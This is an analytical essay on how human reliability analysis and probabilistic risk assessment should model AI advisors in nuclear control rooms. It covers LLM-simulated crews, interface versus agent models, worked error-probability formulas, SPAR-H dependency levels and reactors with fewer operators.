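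A simulator trial could compare these arrangements by giving crews a wrong recommendation. If the real difference were as large as the one between 56% and 97% in the table, about 16 crews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers should record private doubts as well as spoken objections, perhaps by asking each operator for a written diagnosis. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a crew that missed the error from one in which somebody noticed it and kept quiet.

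### Crews played by language models

Licensed crews are expensive to study, so it would be useful to replace some of them with simulations. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate the crews in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Each simulated crew had three agents, with prompts describing their knowledge, duties, rank and behaviour under stress. Plant events followed the historical timeline. The agents spoke in order of rank, and each read the whole conversation before replying.

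A separate agent scored the conversations on measures such as the delay before a correct diagnosis and the suppression of dissent. A run passed if it met all the criteria that the researchers had derived from the real accident:

| Accident | Runs | Runs with usable scores | Passed | Pass rate among usable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 30 | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| Chernobyl | 20 | 19 | 10 | 52.6% |

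These rates are the share of usable runs that resembled a historical failure closely enough to count. They are not human error probabilities, because they don't estimate the share of crews that would fail.

A moderator also steered the agents to fail as the historical crew had. After each round, the moderator gave a hidden correction to any agent that had recovered too early, abandoned the incorrect diagnosis or challenged a superior too strongly. In pilot runs without the moderator, the agents found the right diagnosis or began recovery much earlier than the real operators had.

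The most impressive result is the average delay in the passing Three Mile Island runs, which was 134.8 minutes, close to the historical figure of 138. It is hard to interpret because the moderator, whose job was to prevent an early recovery, had often intervened against agents that were abandoning the wrong diagnosis, mainly in rounds 9 to 12 of 15. Each round represented about ten minutes, and the delays in all the usable runs fell between 130 and 140 minutes. The average therefore reflects both the moderator's interventions and the coarse timing of the rounds.

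Xiao and colleagues also report that the agents suppressed dissent in every usable run, which they attribute to interaction between the agents. But the prompts already included tendencies such as deference to authority, and the moderator corrected agents that challenged it. The language model's training data also very likely included accounts of both accidents. The scoring was unstable, with the measured rate of incorrect procedure decisions ranging from 0% to 100% for each accident.

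TEAM-SimHRA could help researchers think of conversations to look for in a simulator, but using it to estimate how often a crew follows wrong AI advice would be risky. Without the moderator, the agents gave up a wrong diagnosis sooner than the Three Mile Island crew did, so they might also reject wrong advice too readily, which would make the estimated human error probability too low. To correct for this, the moderator would need a record of how real crews responded to similar advice, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

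## Whether an AI advisor is part of the interface or a separate agent

Even when researchers know how often crews follow wrong advice, an analyst must still decide where to use that rate in the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The analyst could treat the advisor as a feature of the control room, like a display, or treat its output as a separate event, like a valve sticking. This choice can determine whether the same advisor appears helpful or harmful.

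### Two ways to model the advisor

In the interface model, the probabilistic risk assessment contains one human failure event, such as "crew fails to isolate generator B in time". The advisor changes that event's performance-influencing factors, such as the rating of the human-system interface, and these factors change the human error probability. The event tree does not represent what the advisor displayed.

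In the agent model, the event tree branches on whether the advisor's output is right or wrong, and then on the crew's action. The human failure event is the same on both advice branches, but its human error probability is different on each. "Agent" means only that the advisor's output is a separate event in the probabilistic risk assessment. It doesn't imply that the software has goals or that anyone should treat it as a colleague.

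Treating an AI advisor as a colleague usually amounts to a version of the interface model. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) look for places where AI could fit in existing methods and suggest the factors for the interface, task complexity or training. A teamwork factor could also cover it if people came to see the system more as a person than as software, which they think sounds like science fiction for now. All of these are performance influencing factors (PIFs), so an analyst who rated "teamwork with the advisor" as good would still have no branch for wrong advice.

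### The case for keeping existing methods

Bye's argument that HRA methods can cope with AI runs roughly as follows:

1. HRA estimates whether people will do what the plant's safety requires of them.
2. That depends on the role the technology gives them, more than on how engineers implemented the technology.
3. AI support gives operators roles they already have with other automation, such as monitoring it and checking its output.
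4. A method that starts from the human can therefore analyze operators who use AI.

A study for the British company EDF Energy, described by Bye and colleagues, gives some support to the second premise. It examined whether older lists of errors still work in modern control rooms. Some lists needed additions to cover computerized procedures and more automation, but a list based on cognition, like the one in IDHEAS-ECA, did not.

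This argument is good on the kinds of mistake people make but weaker on how probable those mistakes are, because the implementation determines when the advice is wrong and whether the same readings always produce the same answer. Bye accepts that regulators will need different limits for language models and for simpler machine learning, so the second premise can only be about the human side of the analysis.

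An earlier paper, Bye's *Human Success* (2024), comes close to the agent model. Bye asks how analysts should define human failure events when people and automation work together. Defining one as "failure of the human to detect automation failure" would blame the human for both failures. Bye suggests identifying the automation's failures separately and then studying the operators' chances to recover from them, much as analysts already do for accidents that begin with an equipment failure. This approach is compatible with a branch for wrong advice.

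### The case for extending them

Hildebrandt's argument, from *Report 5* and the page *Human Reliability Analysis*, goes the other way:

1. An operator's response depends on the AI's recommendation as well as on what operators did earlier.
2. SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA have no standard element for whether a recommendation is right.
3. An analysis without that element can't represent how operators and the AI interact.
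4. All three methods therefore need structural extension, including event tree branches for whether the advice is right and whether the operator follows it.

Hildebrandt's own comparison, *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, slightly weakens the conclusion. It finds that SPAR-H can't handle a response that depends on both a prior action and a recommendation, IDHEAS-ECA handles it partially, and ATHEANA handles it fully because it already sums over different contexts. An IDHEAS-ECA analyst can run the method twice, since its first step includes describing the state of the plant's systems.

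Bye and Hildebrandt therefore disagree less than it seems. A method built around human cognition can analyze the crew on each branch of the PRA's event tree, as Bye argues, but someone has to draw those branches, as Hildebrandt points out. Most of the new structure belongs in the event tree, and the HRA methods can stay largely as they are.

### An advisor as a team member in IDHEAS-ECA

Hildebrandt's suggestion to model the advisor as a team member, described on the page *IDHEAS-ECA*, needs no branches. But under the two rules described earlier, the fifth failure mode covers only coordination between separate teams that have already understood the situation correctly. The NRC also defines a team as a group of people and classifies sensors, instrumentation and interfaces as "systems", a category that would include an advisor.

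If the NRC changed its definitions so that an advisor counted as a separate team, the failure mode would cover a crew and an advisor that were both right but interfered with each other. It still wouldn't cover a crew that accepted the advisor's wrong diagnosis, which is the case that matters most.

Failure of interteam coordination applies when people pass the AI's advice on. Bye mentions expert centres that could use AI and make changes to the plant online. Their staff would be a separate team from the control room crew, so a misunderstanding between the two could be this kind of failure.

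"Human-machine team" can also mean a crew and the equipment it operates. Paglioni, Levine and colleagues use it this way in *Why Do Human-Machine Teams Fail* and don't discuss AI advice. They want HRA to include failure mechanisms, the reasons a failure mode occurs. A crew might check a reading too rarely because of bias, poor coordination or lapses in attention, and bias can itself draw attention away from the reading. This fairly describes a crew that sees "generator A" on the screen and stops looking at B's radiation monitor.

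Paglioni and colleagues draw these causes as a network in which a poor interface is a starting point, because they regard its causes as a design matter outside HRA. Wrong advice, however, has causes inside the accident, such as a failed monitor. To add wrong advice to the network, an analyst would need a node for the advice and an arrow to it from the state of the plant, which amounts to the agent model in a different notation.

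### The formula for right and wrong advice

Let q be the probability that the advice is wrong in the accident being modelled. In the agent model,

P(fail) = q × P(fail given wrong advice) + (1 − q) × P(fail given right advice).

Suppose q is 0.05, and crews fail to isolate generator B in time in 30% of accidents with wrong advice and 0.2% with right advice. These values are invented. The HEP is

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0169.

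If unaided crews fail 1% of the time, the advisor has made the plant less safe, even though it is right 19 times out of 20 and cuts the failure rate to a fifth whenever it is right. The advisor breaks even when

q = (0.01 − 0.002) / (0.3 − 0.002) ≈ 0.027,

so it has to be right in more than 97.3% of these accidents before it helps.

The unaided HEP of 0.01 is also the starting value for a diagnosis in SPAR-H, which Hildebrandt summarizes on the page *SPAR-H*. An analyst using the interface model might give the advisor the best interface rating, which halves the HEP to 0.005. This is less than a third of 0.0169 and leads to the opposite conclusion about whether to install the advisor. The analyst could get the right answer with a multiplier of 1.69, but would first have to know q, and would need a different multiplier for every accident.

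Adding Hildebrandt's branch for the crew's response splits the same total into four parts:

| Advice | Crew's response | Probability | Chance of failing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows it | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.0125 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 0.0375 | 0.067 | 0.0025 |
| Right | Follows it | 0.9405 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Right | Rejects it | 0.0095 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |

Nine in ten crews that reject correct advice still isolate the generator in time, so counting every rejection as a failure in a PRA would overstate the risk. Crews that reject wrong advice fail more often than unaided crews because they have spent time on the advice.

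The inputs to the formula can also affect each other. Suppose an improved advisor lowers q to 0.02. If crews behave as before, the HEP falls to 0.008 and the advisor now helps. But crews may check a more reliable advisor less often. If their failure rate when the advice is wrong doubles to 0.6, the HEP is 0.014, again worse than having no advisor. Skogstad and colleagues describe how this could happen gradually, with people relying on a system more as it improves until they are only nominally in the decision loop.

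### Why q belongs to one accident

A PRA multiplies the HEP by the frequency of a particular accident sequence, so q has to be the advisor's error rate in that sequence. Its average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated accidents and the advisor is wrong in 10 of them, an accuracy of 99%. With q = 0.01, the HEP is about 0.005, half that of an unaided crew. But 20 of the runs were tube ruptures, and the advisor was wrong in four of them. For a tube rupture, q is 0.2 and the HEP is about 0.062, six times that of an unaided crew.

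Although twenty runs are a small sample, the 90% interval for q, roughly 0.07 to 0.40, lies entirely above the break-even point.

Errors are likely to cluster like this because many PRA sequences combine an accident with failed equipment, including instruments the advisor depends on, and developers may have few such combinations in their training data. One accident may therefore need two values of q, as in the earlier example of the failed radiation monitor. Hildebrandt's page *NUREG-1792* lists defining human failure events for specific scenarios, instead of generically, among the NRC's good practices for HRA, and the same practice makes sense for q.

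A deliberate attack would need to be analyzed separately. Bye and colleagues point out that HRA researchers understand little about the errors operators make when an attacker has falsified their indications. A developer who measured q with random sensor faults would learn nothing about an attacker who chose which sensors to falsify.

Measuring q doesn't require a crew. About 110 simulated tube ruptures without a wrong diagnosis would lower the 95% upper limit on q to the break-even point of 0.027. The simulations would have to vary as real ruptures do in leak size, the plant's starting condition and the state of its instruments.

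### SPAR-H and the next action

Wrong advice can affect more than one action. After isolating a steam generator, the crew has to lower the coolant pressure below the pressure in the ruptured one. An advisor that still wrongly identifies generator A as ruptured gives the crew the wrong target pressure.

Analysts use the term dependency for the way one human failure makes the next more likely. According to the NRC, existing models assess it between two consecutive human failure events. SPAR-H takes its approach from THERP, in which dependency has discrete levels from zero to complete, as Herberger and Boring of Idaho National Laboratory describe. With N for the HEP of the second action on its own:

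| Dependency | HEP after a first failure | With N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

To choose a dependency level, the SPAR-H analyst considers whether the same crew performs both actions, how close the actions are in time and place, and whether the crew gets additional cues between them. The advisor's message could count as an additional cue. But in SPAR-H an additional cue can only lower the dependency or leave it unchanged, so wrong advice would get the same credit as right advice. Hildebrandt has this limit in mind in *Report 5*. The levels connect one human failure to another and do not account for a recommendation that arrives between them.

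An analyst can get around the limit by placing the branch for right or wrong advice before both actions. Suppose dependency between the actions is high with wrong advice and low with right advice, and the advisor doesn't change its diagnosis. In the earlier example, wrong advice contributed 0.015 of the total HEP of 0.0169, so 89% of the crews that failed the first action had wrong advice, and they still have it for the second. The average HEP for the second action among all crews that failed the first is a little over 0.45. Using q = 0.05 again for the second action would give about 0.08, less than a fifth of that.

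With the fork in place, SPAR-H's dependency formulas apply unchanged to each branch. The NRC's newer dependency model is more detailed because it identifies which failure modes and performance-influencing factors the first failure affects, but it also starts from a failed human action.

### Reactors with fewer operators

It becomes harder to avoid treating an AI advisor as a separate agent as automation takes over more of the work. Arigi and Bye (2024), in *Needs for change of human reliability analysis for new advanced reactors*, expect operators of these plants to do more monitoring and less hands-on work. Some designs might put one person in charge of one or more reactors, with no colleague to check the advice. Arigi and Bye want analysts to treat people and automation as a "joint cognitive system", in which neither can be understood on its own. They also want HRA to assess whether an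 operator could notice that the automation was working from wrong input, as it did on the 737 MAX.

Suppose the automation in such a plant isolates the ruptured generator by itself. The operators have no part in the isolation unless it goes wrong, so the formula shrinks to

P(fail) = q × P(operators don't correct it in time).

In the agent model, PRA analysts treat advice the way they already treat ordinary equipment. If a pump fails to start automatically, for example, the event tree can include an operator who starts it by hand.

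Arigi and Bye also report that operators controlling several reactors in a simulated control room for a six-reactor plant rarely mistook one reactor for another, and dealt with the mistake easily when it happened. This result should discourage analysts from adding new failure events too freely, even when the error seems plausible. However, the results were preliminary, and evidence from real plants is still lacking. Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, notes in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption that small modular reactors need fewer operators.

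### Four harder cases

An alarm filter doesn't recommend anything, so if it hides the radiation alarm for generator B, the crew loses a cue but isn't steered toward generator A. If this happens in 1% of tube ruptures and raises the HEP from 0.01 to 0.03, the total HEP rises by only 0.0002, which a PIF for missing information can cover. The filter needs its own branch if the remaining alarms look like a different accident, because it then misleads the crew much as a wrong diagnosis would.

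**A ranked list of diagnoses** can be partly right. With invented numbers for a tube rupture:

| Position of the right diagnosis | Probability | HEP | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.002 | 0.0017 |
| Lower on the list | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0024 |
| Missing | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.0090 |

The total is about 0.013. An analyst with only two branches would have to count the middle row as either right advice, which gives 0.011, or wrong advice, which gives 0.047. The list therefore needs three branches, and developers should report how often the right diagnosis is in each position.

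A conversational assistant fits the formula least well because its answer depends on the question. An operator who suspects generator A may ask about A's radiation reading, get a correct answer and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Another operator may ask nothing. Running the model alone can't measure a fixed q, because the crew's behaviour affects what the model outputs as well as what happens afterwards.

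The analyst could define the branches by whether the crew, when it decides, has read support for the right generator, the wrong one, or neither. Estimating the branch probabilities would take sessions with real crews. A designer could simplify the problem by having the assistant give a standard diagnosis before answering questions. The standard diagnosis would then have its own q, although the later conversation could still change the crew's mind.

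An advisor that can act is automation, so it needs the agent model. It matters what the software does when the crew doesn't respond. Suppose 100 crews get a wrong recommendation to isolate generator A, and 25 accept it, 65 reject it and 10 are too busy to answer. The software isolates the wrong generator in 25 cases if it waits for approval, and in 35 if it acts unless someone objects. An interface rating for ease of use might even favour the second arrangement, since it needs fewer clicks.

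### A criterion for choosing

These cases suggest that the analyst should use the agent model if a wrong output would point the crew toward a particular wrong action and q × P(fail given wrong advice) is more than a tenth of the HEP with right advice. The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, but below it the difference between the models would usually be smaller than the other uncertainties in the HEP.

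Wrong advice from the tube-rupture advisor contributes 0.015, compared with a human error probability of 0.002 when the advice is right, so it needs its own branches. The alarm filter contributes only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so the interface model is good enough.

Some advisors need branches even if their contribution is small. An output that affects several human actions creates a dependency that SPAR-H misses. An advisor that shares a sensor with equipment or displays elsewhere in the PRA can fail with them, and a PIF rating can't represent that.

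To apply the rule, the analyst needs a rough value of q before choosing a model. If nobody can supply one, the agent model is still the better choice, because it leaves the missing value visibly blank, whereas the interface model would have a favourable rating in its place.

### What each choice costs

The interface model takes little effort and uses tables that analysts already have, but Skogstad and colleagues point out that nobody set the values in those tables with AI in mind. As with computer-based procedures, the model also makes it easy to count one weakness under several PIFs. It treats the advisor's mistakes as human error. A utility that saw an HEP of 0.0169 might give its operators more training, even though 89% of that figure came from accidents in which the advisor was wrong first.

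The agent model needs more branches and more estimates, and it allows its own form of double counting. If an analyst adds a branch for wrong advice and also doubles the HEP on every branch because the advisor is unreliable, the total rises from 0.0169 to 0.0338, even though q already accounts for that unreliability. PIFs on each branch should describe only the remaining influences on the crew, such as whether they can see the readings behind the diagnosis. Similarly, if the event tree already has a branch for a failed radiation monitor, the q on the other branches shouldn't include errors that the failed monitor would cause.

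The larger drawback is missing data, since no nuclear study has measured how often crews fail when an AI advisor gives right advice and when it gives wrong advice. The formula can still help decide what to measure first. In the example, doubling either q or the failure rate with wrong advice raises the HEP to about 0.032, whereas doubling the failure rate with right advice raises it only to 0.019.

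An analyst who does not know how often crews fail after wrong advice can assume that they always do. The break-even value of q is then 0.008 / 0.998, or about 0.008. A developer could support a claim that q is below this with about 375 error-free simulated tube ruptures, and the advisor would then be worth having even if crews never caught its mistakes. That conclusion would still depend on the 0.002 failure probability for crews with right advice, which would take about 1,500 error-free attempts to demonstrate.

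All of these estimates apply to one version of the advisor. Skogstad and colleagues note that any analysis of a system that keeps learning would quickly go out of date. A plant would have to keep the model fixed between analyses, or repeat the simulated accidents after every update and check whether crews had started to trust the advisor more.
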